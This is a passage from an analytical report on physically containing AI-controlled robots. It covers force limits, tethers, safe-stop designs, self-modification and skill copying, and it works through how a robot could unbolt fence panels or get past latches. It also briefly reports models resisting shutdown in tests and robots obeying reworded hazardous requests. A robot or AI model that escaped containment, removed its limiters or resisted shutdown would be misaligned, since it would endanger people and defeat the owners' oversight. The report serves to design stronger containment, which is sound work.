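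|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres | 5 newton-metres | 14 newton-metres |
| 0.2 metres | 10 newton-metres | 28 newton-metres |
| 0.5 metres | 25 newton-metres | 70 newton-metres |
| 1 metre | 50 newton-metres | 140 newton-metres |

The nuts on a car wheel typically need a little over 100 newton-metres of torque, so a robot gentle enough to work beside people could loosen them with a one-metre bar.

ISO 10218 now has a class for weaker robots, Class I. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives its limits as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. Fifty newtons on a 0.2-metre wrench is exactly enough for the 10 newton-metre fastener. The speed limit helps somewhat more. At 250 millimetres per second, each full turn of the wrench takes about 5 seconds, so a bolt that needs ten turns takes 50 seconds and the panel with twenty bolts takes almost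 17 minutes. But if each bolt spins freely after its first turn, the robot can finish unscrewing it with its fingertips at about half a second per turn. The whole panel then takes a little over three minutes, not counting the time to move between bolts, which is too fast for the guard who needs five minutes to arrive.

An owner could lower the force limit further, but the robot would soon stop being useful. Lifting a 5 kg bag of shopping takes 49 newtons, almost as much as loosening the bolt. A force limit can't separate these two jobs because they differ mainly in skill and purpose, not force.

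A weak robot can still injure someone when it holds something sharp. Control Design reports that at a 2016 conference, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked whether an inherently weak robot is acceptable if its job is manipulating a knife. Fifty newtons spread over a square centimetre of padded fingertip gives a pressure of 0.5 newtons per square millimetre. Along 2 centimetres of a blade a tenth of a millimetre thick, the same force gives 25 newtons per square millimetre, fifty times as much. Many other harmful acts, such as opening a gas tap or pressing the wrong button on a control panel, also take little force.

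Contact-force limits protect well against collisions, as their designers intended, but they barely restrict what a skilled robot hand can do with a tool.

### Removing hands, tools and computing

Supporters of limiting the robot's body can argue for removing its hands. A robot that carries trays through a hospital needs wheels and a shelf, and without hands it can't turn a wrench, however much training it gets. For this reason, Vermeer and colleagues regard specialized robots as less risky than general-purpose ones.

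Designers can often give a robot something less versatile than a hand for picking things up, such as a suction cup, which lifts boxes well but holds a wrench badly. They can also give its arm fewer joints. An arm needs at least six independent movements to place a tool at any position and angle within its reach, because an object can shift along three directions and rotate about three axes. Many packing robots have only four, enough to move a gripper anywhere in the workspace and turn it about a vertical axis. Such an arm might unscrew a bolt from above, but it could not line up a wrench with a bolt in an upright fence panel. More training would not change that, although a specially shaped tool might.

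The tools can also be removed, as in the enclosed cell, but a kitchen robot without knives or a repair robot without screwdrivers is much less useful.

Limiting the robot's computing power is attractive because it leaves the useful body intact. If the onboard processor can run only a small model trained to fold laundry, an intruder cannot make it run a large one that plans and improvises. But the robot could still receive instructions by radio from a large model running elsewhere, so its wireless reception needs to be limited too. Developers may also learn to make small models more capable, so a processor that is a strict limit today could be a loose one in five years, whereas better software cannot replace a missing hand.

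If every update has to come through a cable while the robot is at rest, the owner at least knows when the robot may have gained new skills and can test it before it goes back to work. An intruder also can't use the radio to install new software on thousands of robots at once. The cable does not protect against a bad update from the manufacturer, which would also arrive through the authorized station.

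All these measures suit robots with one job, but many robots now in development are valuable because they can do many jobs with their hands. Melonie Wise, then at Agility Robotics, told Tech Briefs that "the core value of a humanoid is to go out and touch things." Vermeer and colleagues accept that restricting such robots has an economic cost. A home robot that is supposed to cook, tidy and mend things needs almost all the abilities that make it a containment problem, so least functionality permits them.

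### Power as a limiter

A robot stops when its power runs out, so its owner can also limit it through the size of its battery. A humanoid with a one-kilowatt-hour battery that uses 500 watts on average could run for two hours, long enough to walk almost 11 kilometres at 1.5 metres per second. This battery would limit how long the robot could stay at large, but it would hardly affect an escape that takes ten minutes. A battery one-twentieth as large would run the robot for six minutes, long enough to walk about 540 metres.

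A mains tether is a stricter limit, because the robot can go only as far as the cable reaches and its owner can switch it off from the other side of a wall. The robot may still need a small onboard reserve to stop without falling. At 500 watts, ten seconds of controlled stopping takes 5,000 joules, or 1.4 watt-hours. That is about a tenth of what a phone battery holds, and too little to take the robot far. Tethers snag and tangle, but this is a small inconvenience for a robot that works at one bench.

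Manufacturers are trying to remove the energy limit, because a robot that spends half the day charging does half as much work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* lists sustained uptime as one of four things that must improve before companies deploy humanoids on a large scale. In July 2025 the Chinese manufacturer UBTech introduced the Walker S2, a humanoid that swaps its own batteries. It has two packs and can run on one while it replaces the other at a charging rack. UBTech says the swap takes about three minutes.

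A robot that depends on people to recharge it is limited by its battery, however skillful it is. Once it can swap its own battery pack, the limit depends on whether it can get more charged packs, and it can probably also use a wall socket. The owner can lock up the spare packs or install a rack that releases one only when a person approves. These precautions are useful, but they rely on locks and latches, the barriers that growing dexterity weakens most.

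### Stopping a robot that has to balance

On a welding arm, an emergency stop cuts the power and the brakes hold the arm still. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls when the power is cut. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kg, and warn that a falling one could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person. If the robot's centre of mass drops by 0.75 metres, the fall releases about 490 joules, six times the energy of the 70 kg humanoid that walked into a fence in the earlier example.

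Machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, which isn't true of a walking robot. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. A humanoid needs something like the standards' category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, rather than a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately.

To test this, Ding and colleagues built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell around a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a certified safety controller sent the stop command by radio. They also programmed the robot to stand still if communication failed. They interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and every time the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The stop can't be made arbitrarily fast, because a robot in mid-step has to put its foot down first, and one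 that brakes too abruptly may topple.

The estimated worst-case response time after a person breaks the light curtain is about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the standard assumes, covers 1.76 metres, which is more than the depth of the cell. The curtain would have to stand at least that far from the hazard, and farther if the robot might be walking toward the curtain.

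Researchers are also training robots to judge whether they can stop. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated emergency stops at many points in a robot's task and trained a network to predict which would succeed. The network can trigger a stop before the robot gets into a state from which it would fall. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained one stopping policy for different tasks. It succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated stops, but did worse at speeds above about 2 metres per second. When their system predicts that the robot will fail to stop upright, it lets the robot fall with its joints damped to soften the impact.

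At a success rate of 96.4%, about one stop in 28 failed. Many of the simulated starting positions were deliberately unlike those in training, so stops should succeed more often in ordinary work. Even so, nobody can yet assign such a stop a failure rate like that of the two contactors. Ding and colleagues could use established methods to assess their light curtain and safety controller, but not the last step, in which the robot's own balancing software brings it to a halt.

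Relying on the balancing software to stop the robot is even more of a problem for containment than for accidents, because a person who has taken over the software can keep the robot moving, and so could a model that controls it. A separate circuit can solve this by cutting the power a fixed time after somebody presses the stop button, say two seconds, whatever the software does. The software can use that time to bring the robot to a standstill. If it doesn't, the robot falls over when the power goes. The fall is dangerous if people are nearby, but in an empty enclosure it may damage only the robot, so the owner can cut the power immediately.

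An early version of Agility Robotics' Digit had an external safety controller, and the robot would fall if communication with it failed. The company then moved a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. It still keeps deployed robots behind barriers when their motion or stability could endanger employees. Its next model, Digit 5, is meant to work without a cage and to ship in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026).

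Standards are beginning to address these risks. A draft called ISO 25785-1 starts from the fail-passive problem, covering industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes robots in homes. ISO lists it as a committee draft, with a second part to follow on integrating the industrial robots into workplaces. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that a Chinese humanoid standard requires a "minimum risk condition", in which a robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation freezes or slowly lowers its arms. However, *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) points out that interrupting an action midway can create new risks. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil would be an example.

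Designers can avoid most of these problems by leaving out the legs. A robot on a broad wheeled base with a low centre of mass stays upright when it loses power, so an ordinary circuit can stop it without relying on its software. It can't climb stairs, but many factories, warehouses and hospitals have level floors. Under the principle of least functionality, a manufacturer would have to explain why a robot for such a place needs to walk.

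## The case that containment weakens as dexterity grows

A limiter built into a robot is often within reach of the robot's hands. Alt and colleagues argue that a robot with physical access to its own hardware could modify it and remove its guardrails, which makes safety devices on the robot much harder to secure. Fences have a related weakness, because people build gates and panels for hands to open. On this view, enclosures and limiters work partly because robots are clumsy, and they will weaken as robots become more dexterous.

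### Who makes the case

Alt and colleagues focus mainly on what could go wrong once poor dexterity no longer limits robots. Besides self-modification, they worry about how to stop robots already at work. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own servers, but shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Fifty technicians who each visited eight homes a day would need 25 days to reach 10,000 robots. Alt and colleagues describe these points as their current intuitions and cite no case of a robot removing its own safety device.

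A permanent network connection would let the company stop its robots remotely, but Alt and colleagues warn that it would also create security risks and threaten privacy. The shutdown receiver that Vermeer and colleagues propose would ease this conflict if it could only stop the robot. An intruder who took over the receiver could then cause a nuisance, and perhaps make a walking robot fall over, but could not steer the robot.

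In *The case for physical AI safety*, Häon and Stocking, who are launching the Physical AI Safety Institute, illustrate an AI system's dependence on people with a lawsuit. It alleges that Google's Gemini told a user to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck at Miami International Airport. The user gave up waiting for the truck and went home. A robot with capable hands would have made the user unnecessary.

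*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), an essay republished by the Oxford Martin School, makes the boldest claim. Engineers could once map the path of a robot arm and put a cage around it, but Barez thinks nobody can build "a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a concrete room can hold a robot too weak to break out even if nobody can predict its movements. Barez's own remedies are partly physical: zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and an emergency brake that does not depend on the AI. The claim is more convincing about hospitals and homes, where a cage around the robot would have to include the people it serves.

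In the 2025 conference version of their paper, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, Perlo and colleagues also judge existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient for robots of this kind. Barez co-wrote that paper, and Alt and colleagues say they agree with Häon and Stocking, so these are not four independent judgments.

### The argument in five premises

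None of these authors sets out the whole argument in order, but their points fit together roughly like this:

1. Many barriers work only because the robot lacks skill or tools.
2. Progress in robotics supplies the missing skill and tools.
3. A useful robot's enclosure needs openings for its work, for parts and for repairs.
4. A limiter on the robot is within the robot's reach.
5. Once one robot has learned a skill, its developer can copy the skill to all the others.

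If all five are true, each gain in dexterity weakens fences and limiters together, and does so at every site.

### Missing skill and missing tools

The first premise holds for latches, bolts and padlocks, but not for walls and pits. It also fails for a solid door with its lock and hinges on the outside, because the robot can't reach them.

Häon and Stocking estimate that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build foundation models that would give robots the manipulation skills they lack. But Häon and Stocking concede that, for now, it would be easier for a frontier AI system to get a person to do a task than to control a robot to do it.

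However, training does not supply tools. Suppose a robot that obeys the 140-newton force limit tries to loosen a bolt by squeezing its head, 17 millimetres across, between two rubber fingertip pads. Friction lets each pad push sideways with about half the squeezing force, or 70 newtons. Each pad acts 8.5 millimetres from the centre of the bolt, so the total torque is 2 × 70 × 0.0085, or about 1.2 newton-metres. The bolt in the earlier example needs 10 newton-metres, about eight times as much. Practice might improve the grip somewhat, but is unlikely to improve it by that much.

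A dexterous robot without tools can do little against a steel barrier. This is a good reply to the argument that containment weakens as dexterity grows, provided the robot can do its job without tools. But the reply assumes that the robot has to open the barrier itself. A robot that can talk could ask a visitor to open the gate, so better hands would give it a second way out.

If a barrier depends on a robot's lack of skill, someone has to check periodically that the robot still lacks it. Perlo and colleagues find no adequate system for doing so. They think it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which currently test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate AI-driven robots. Reliable benchmarks for such robots are also scarce. A laboratory could therefore correctly certify a latch without anyone knowing whether next year's robot could open it.

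### Openings in the enclosure

The number of openings an enclosure needs depends on what the robot does. A robot that only packs boxes needs a slot for a conveyor belt. If it also stocks shelves, fetches parts and cleans up, it needs a door that it can use many times a day. Dexterity therefore weakens an enclosure because the robot gets better at opening it and the owner has more reason to leave it open.

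In a home, the only enclosure is the house, and builders choose door handles and window catches that children and people with weak hands can use. According to Perlo and colleagues, the EU's Machinery Regulation forbids a machine from acting "beyond its defined task and movement space". A welding arm's movement space is its cell, but a robot that tidies a house needs to move through the whole house and handle nearly everything inside, so the rule would hardly constrain it.

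Some openings remain safe however skilled the robot becomes, because dexterity does not make it smaller. A humanoid with a rigid chest 25 centimetres deep can't get through a 20-centimetre slot, although it might reach an arm through and work something on the other side. A hatch with two doors, only one of which can open at a time, lets parts in and out without leaving a clear path, provided the mechanism linking the doors is outside. Owners can also keep the large maintenance door shut until a technician has removed the robot's battery. These measures are practical in a factory, but a hospital ward could use almost none of them.

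### Limiters within the robot's reach

Alt and colleagues' point about self-modification applies to some limiters much more than others. A mechanical stop or a separate safety controller is an extra part, so removing it would leave the robot less limited. But if the robot is limited by a small motor, a missing hand or an arm with only four joints, there is nothing to remove. It would have to obtain a stronger motor or a hand and fit it to itself, probably while part of its body was out of action. That takes parts as well as skill, and few homes have spare robot arms.

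A single arm also can't hold a tool to its own wrist, and many arms can't bend far enough to work on their own base, but a second robot could reach both. Alt and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which robots build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. Perlo and colleagues list whether to allow robots to build other robots as an open policy question. A workshop where robots repair one another would bring together the skills, tools and parts needed for self-modification, and would give each robot a legitimate reason to handle another's limiters.

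Engineers can design a limiter so that any disturbance to it stops the robot. The robot could still damage the limiter but would gain nothing by doing so. This design causes some extra stoppages, since wear and vibration can also disturb the limiter.

Physical self-modification is still largely a forecast. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, list the body among five things that can change after a humanoid goes into service, and find that current safeguards largely overlook it. The bodily changes they describe are mostly wear, damage and upgrades, which the robot's software must account for. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) also discusses robots whose bodies evolve, and recommends checking such changes for feasibility and safety. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, exclude robots that rebuild themselves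 from their review. The nearest commercial example may be the Walker S2, which swaps its own batteries.

Robots that revise their own software are much closer. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a robot using physical experience to improve both its performance and its way of improving. The paper found no system that fully meets this definition, but it did find substantial progress on self-improvement. The components that such a robot may revise include its controller code, so it could change a limit written into that code even if it had no hands.

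Zhou and colleagues propose keeping an independent evaluator outside the system, with tests that the self-improving part cannot read, train on or modify. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for protecting safety limits in a similar way. In seven simulated episodes, a robot's gripper touched the table because the back of one finger sat 12 millimetres lower than the fingertip. The software reported only the fingertip's position, so the AI agent controlling the robot could not work out how much clearance it needed, however often it revised its own instructions. The paper concludes that the limit should be a protected constraint in the layer that carries out movements. An agent that rewrites its own safety limits could therefore get them wrong without trying to evade them.

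### Moving the limiter off the robot

The same principle applies to hardware, which gives another reply to the argument. If the robot can reach a limiter on its own body, the owner can put the limiter somewhere else. If the robot runs on a mains tether, a supply on the far side of a wall can cap its power as well as cut it off. On 200 watts, a 70 kg robot could lift its own weight at no more than about 0.3 metres per second. It could not raise that limit by modifying itself, unless it found a way to store energy first.

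A power cap would not prevent careful work with a tool, though. Pushing a wrench with 50 newtons at 250 millimetres per second, the limits for a Class I robot, takes 12.5 watts, about as much as an LED bulb. A robot with a supply too weak for that could not do most useful jobs. Such external limiters can keep a robot slow and close to its socket, but they don't reduce its dexterity.

Robots that run on batteries offer fewer places for an external limiter. One is the charging station, which could block charging for a robot that had failed an inspection. But a robot with two hours of charge left could keep running for up to two hours before the block had any effect.

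Developers can also keep the robot's model on a remote server and cut off access when something goes wrong. Häon and Stocking point out that this is largely how companies prevent misuse of their most capable language models today. But a robot has to react quickly and keep working when its connection drops, so manufacturers have strong incentives to put the model on board. Anyone who has the robot then also has the model, and can try to hack it or retrain it to remove its guardrails. A compromise would be to control fast movements on board and do the planning on a server. If the developer cut the connection, the robot could no longer plan, though it might still finish what it was doing.

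### Copying skills from robot to robot

A developer can send a new skill, such as opening a lock, as a file to every robot of the same model, whereas a burglar can teach it to other burglars only one at a time. Identical robots running identical software then have exactly the same skill.

Skills can also pass between AI models. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm and turn what it learned into skill files, which contain advice, reusable code and records of failed attempts. They then tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the files on the same type of arm. Each test covered six easy tasks, such as opening a drawer, with five trials per task. Sol succeeded in 4 of 30 trials without the files and 21 of 30 with them. Its success at pressing a button rose from none of the five trials to all five.

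Sol was still very slow. Its successful trials with the files took about 30 minutes on average, and pressing the button took 25. A guard five minutes away would have time to stop a robot working at this speed. Files from a different task were also less dependable. In simulation, they raised Sol's first-attempt success rate from 30% to 44% but lowered Anthropic's Opus 5's from 60% to 56%. A skill copied for one kind of latch might therefore help little with another.

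Copying works less well between robots with different bodies:

- *SkelWAM* (2026) reports 43.3% success on average when a model controlled ten types of robot without further training. On two of the four groups of tasks, the rate was only 15% and 18%.
- *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports 55% success on four tasks with an arm for which the model had seen no demonstrations of those tasks. Two versions without the system's full shared description of robot movements managed 7.5% and 12.5%.
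- *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) found that models trained on a single robot hand often learn to exploit peculiarities of that hand, which do not carry over to others.

These differences give some protection to an owner with several makes of robot, but that protection may not last, since the purpose of this research is to remove the differences. Robots of a single model are also usually simpler to manage.

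Once one robot has learned a skill, the skill can be copied to others, however long it took to learn. Luo and colleagues note that each physical trial takes robot time and supervision, causes wear, and may require somebody to reset the scene afterwards. Only the first robot has to go through these trials. The owner's countermeasures are harder to spread, because a new skill can reach ten thousand robots overnight, while stronger latches have to be physically delivered. Updating robots by cable would slow the spread of a skill, and testing each update on one robot before releasing it to the rest would give the owner some warning.

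Copying a skill to more robots does not get them past a wall or make up for a missing hand, because no skill overcomes these barriers directly. The five premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than Barez's. Barriers that rely on clumsiness will weaken, possibly at many sites at once, but those that rely on strength, size, distance or missing parts will mostly hold. Like limits on the body, though, these more durable barriers mostly suit robots that do one job in one place.

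### Ability and motive

A robot that can open a gate may never have a reason to do so. Most people could climb out of a ground-floor office window, but very few do. None of the five premises is about motive, so someone could accept them all and still expect most fences to work because no robot will try to get past them.

Häon and Stocking partly support this reply. The behavior alleged in the Gemini lawsuit arose during a long conversation with a person, and they know of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals "in a vacuum". They add that home robots will also have long interactions with people and will probably need long-term memory, which could make their behavior hard to predict.

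In tests, AI models have resisted shutdown. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that models have also acted outside their intended test environment, although Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. A robot may likewise try to get past a fence just because its assigned task requires something on the other side.

People can also supply a motive, so a robot that would never leave on its own initiative might leave because someone told it to. Barez and colleagues found that AI-controlled robots refused plainly malicious commands but complied with hazardous requests after the researchers reworded them.

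Robots with no motive to escape will try less often, but this doesn't make any barrier stronger. An owner who counts on the lack of motive is relying on the model's training, and containment is supposed to work even if the training has failed. Fewer attempts do still mean fewer escapes. If one robot in a thousand ever tries to leave and its latch stops half of all attempts, only one in two thousand gets out, and someone who owns ten robots might accept that risk.

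That estimate assumes that each robot acts independently. A hacked update or a flaw in training could give all robots that share software the same aim on the same day, and the same update could give them the skill to act on it. The share that tried to leave would then be far higher than one in a thousand. If their owners had all bought the same latch, a method that opened one latch would probably open the others.

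## How fast robot hands are improving

The three views on containment differ in urgency depending on how fast robots' manipulation improves. Owners who think robots will need twenty years to master latches and bolts can keep their present fences for now, but those who expect it next year should already be ordering stronger ones.

Most of the evidence on how fast robot hands are improving comes from household chores and factory assembly. Few published tests involve cages, but these tasks use many of the same skills a robot would need to escape one.

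### The skills an escape would need

To unbolt a fence panel from the inside, a robot has to pick up a wrench, fit it over a bolt head, turn it without slipping, and repeat this for every bolt. Other ways out involve keys, handles or latches. Touch helps with much of this work because the robot's hand often blocks the camera's view of the object it is holding. The bolts and latches will also be unfamiliar unless someone has trained the robot on that particular fence.

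Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. Suppose a robot must remove twenty bolts from a panel and has a 94% chance of removing each one. With one try per bolt, it removes all twenty only 29% of the time. If it can retry each failed bolt once, with the same chance of success, it removes them all 93% of the time. Adding more bolts is therefore a weak defence against a robot that can try again. An owner might do better to make mistakes hard to recover from, for example by putting a grating under the panel so that a dropped wrench falls through it and out of reach.

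### Where robots stood in February 2026

For Epoch AI's survey, Rivière and Denain chose fourteen tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, they took the best robot of any shape and looked at its success rate, speed compared with a person, cost, and how well it handled new objects and places. They then put the task into one of five stages.

| Stage | What robots have shown | Examples |
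|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Inserting keys, connecting cables inside a PC |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Folding laundry, sorting packages |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Delivering food |
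| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven economic value | Picking warehouse goods |

Warehouse picking was the only manipulation task in the top stage. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that it was over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. But picking is simple, and a company can design the warehouse around the robot.

Using keys was much harder. The American company Physical Intelligence had shown a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door at about a fifth of human speed. The robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which made Rivière and Denain suspect that the company had trained it on those particular locks. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average across a set of household challenges that included using keys, but the rate for keys alone could be well above or below that.

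The roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots in September 2025, expecting the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson also warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

Furniture assembly, the task closest to taking a fence apart, was in the lowest stage. In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. Rivière and Denain concluded that nobody had yet shown a robot using tools and handling varied parts as furniture assembly requires.

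Ordinary doors were less of an obstacle to robots. Rivière and Denain list three groups whose robots had opened doors in research settings, and Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes two humanoids that opened doors and tidied a bedroom in under two minutes.

Overall, robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people, and in February this slowness alone gave owners a good deal of protection. In the earlier worked example, a skilled person took 10 minutes on average to get through a door, guards took 8 minutes to arrive, and the chance of interruption was 64%. A robot that took three times as long would need half an hour on average, and the chance of interruption would rise to about 89%, just under the 90% limit that the sensor imposes.

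Rivière and Denain found that autonomy works best in controlled or forgiving surroundings. This poses a slight problem for containment, because a robot cell is highly controlled. The lighting and the position of the latch stay the same, and the robot may see the latch every working day.

### Progress since February

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced its Helix 2.5 model on 17 September 2026 and tested it in 30 homes around San Francisco. 박 (2026) gives the number of trials for each chore in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. Figure compared two versions of the model that differed only in whether they had been pretrained on Index, the company's large dataset of human activity.

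| Chore | What counted as success | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet spread flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |

The robot had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Under such strict rules, a highly capable robot can still get a modest score. If the robot had the same independent chance of collecting each of 14 toys, a 40% chance of collecting them all means a chance of about 94% per toy, the figure used for the bolts above.

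Figure trained the robot on each of the three chores elsewhere, but collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the training data. The result shows that the robot's skills transfer to new homes and objects, but not that they transfer to new kinds of work.

For containment, the transfer that matters may be applying a skill the robot already has to new objects in a new place. A robot that tightens bolts on a production line all day would only have to use that skill on the bolts in its fence, while a robot that has never used a wrench is unlikely to teach itself there. Owners of assembly robots should therefore worry about results like Figure's sooner than owners of robots that pack boxes.

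In November, the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin brought results on finer work, such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Nvidia presented GR00T 2 there, a model that anticipates how its actions will change the scene. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports three figures from an evaluation on 50 tasks:

- With no demonstrations of the tasks, it completed 40 of them at least once.
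- With one demonstration of each task, it succeeded 71% of the time on average.
- With five, it succeeded 95% of the time.

A person who has taken over a robot could quite easily supply five demonstrations by buying the same model of latch and recording the robot opening it under remote control. The robot cannot yet open an unfamiliar latch, but that limit hardly matters against this kind of attacker, who can train it on the latch first.

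Robots look less capable on harder benchmarks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 real-world tasks for three types of robot. The simulated tasks test precision, memory and the ability to carry out long sequences, follow open-ended instructions and cope with new scenes, in which up to 25 stray objects may clutter the table. In one memory task, the robot has to remember an object that has disappeared on a conveyor belt and later pick out a matching one.

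In early October a Chinese model, VPP2, led RoboDojo's simulated tasks with an average success rate of 32.26%, as 高 (2026) reported in *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首*. By 1 December the leader was at 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). The best system still failed almost two times in three. GR00T 2 was also among RoboDojo's leading models in November, so a model can score 95% on one set of tasks and still fail most of the time on another.

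Playground, which runs a robot leaderboard, combines many benchmarks into one index in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The index measures a system's odds of beating π0, an older model from Physical Intelligence. Playground found that these odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than 9-fold in the next three months. At the earlier rate, a 9-fold rise would have taken about two and a half years. A 9-fold rise in the odds of beating π0 does not mean that robots succeed nine times as often.

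Playground's more concrete measure is the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks, that share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks, which are probably the closest to handling fasteners, did not measurably improve during that year, but the best system's odds of success on them rose 21-fold in the following three months.

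An owner who tracked performance on precision tasks until August would have seen no improvement and might reasonably have put off installing a better lock. A sudden gain in skill like the one that followed is a problem for anyone who plans to strengthen an enclosure step by step.

Leaderboards can also mislead. itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a real-robot benchmark on which volunteers compare pairs of systems, and reports that some teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished. Real-robot tests are expensive, so fewer people can check a surprising score. Playground itself notes that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

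### General AI models at the controls

Much of the recent acceleration came from models not built specifically for robots. Playground attributes it to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. In November, language models held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot-control system.

Language models had looked much weaker at controlling robots in July. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, using a simulated arm. The models received camera images and force readings after every movement, and the simulation paused while they chose the next one. Success rates ranged from zero to 5.5%.

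Small changes in equipment greatly improved the models' performance. With a cursor that identified the object at a chosen point and gave its distance, the success rate of the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. All the models also did far better when they supervised a pretrained vision-language-action model instead of steering the arm themselves. On three new tasks that the pretrained model could not do alone, Mythos Preview was the only supervisor to complete a significant share.

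An owner therefore can't judge a robot's skill from its hardware alone. An arm that is harmless under one controller may be able to work a latch under another. Tests of an enclosure would need to use the best model that could plausibly control the robot, including one an intruder might bring.

For now, these systems are slow, as the 25-minute button press in the experiment by Xie and colleagues showed.

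### Whether robots can manage without touch

The best-known argument that progress will stall comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. His argument deserves an answer on its merits, even though his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

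Brooks argues that machine learning's earlier successes depended on having the right information in a usable form. Speech-to-text systems learned from sound that engineers had already divided into short frames and frequency bands, rather than from raw sound. The engineers used what telephone companies had discovered about which parts of the speech signal a listener needs. Brooks makes a similar point about image labelling and language models.

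Brooks argues that companies training humanoids on video leave out the information that matters most for hands, which is force and touch. A film of someone tightening a jar lid shows the movement but not the force. People who steer a robot by remote control feel little or nothing of what it touches, so their recordings have the same gap. Brooks also doubts the hands themselves, because grippers with two parallel fingers have dominated since the 1960s and nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

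Some later evidence goes against Brooks's essay, which relies partly on a list of shortcomings by his colleague Holson, including the lack of force feedback and touch. Holson later told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots inserted keys and spread peanut butter without force sensing, which he had thought those tasks would require. A camera on the wrist records how the rubber fingertips and the object deform, and the model infers the force from the images. Holson admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

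If a simple gripper can turn a key, the poor state of jointed, humanlike hands does little to keep a robot behind a locked fence.

Figure's results test the argument less directly. Pretraining on human activity raised the overall success rate from 8% to 56%, so robots can evidently learn a good deal from people's recorded behavior. But folding towels and collecting toys are tasks well suited to cameras. Holson's original list used towels and T-shirts as examples of work that needs neither strong wrists nor touch. Such work requires precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres, whereas a wrench has to fit a bolt head to within about a millimetre.

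Developers are also adding touch sensing to robot hands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists fingertip sensors and palm cameras among the model's inputs, and Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that the Figure 03 robot's fingertips detect forces as small as three grams. The Helix 2.5 comparison does not measure how much the sensors helped, because Figure varied only the pretraining.

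Brooks seems to have been wrong that robots need touch to learn tasks like turning a key, and may still be right about work that a camera can't see. An owner could, at very little cost, put a latch behind a cover, where a hand can reach it but a wrist camera can't see it. A person could open it by feel, while a robot that infers force from images probably could not. But this barrier too depends on the robot lacking an ability, in this case touch, and companies already sell robots with sensors in their fingertips.

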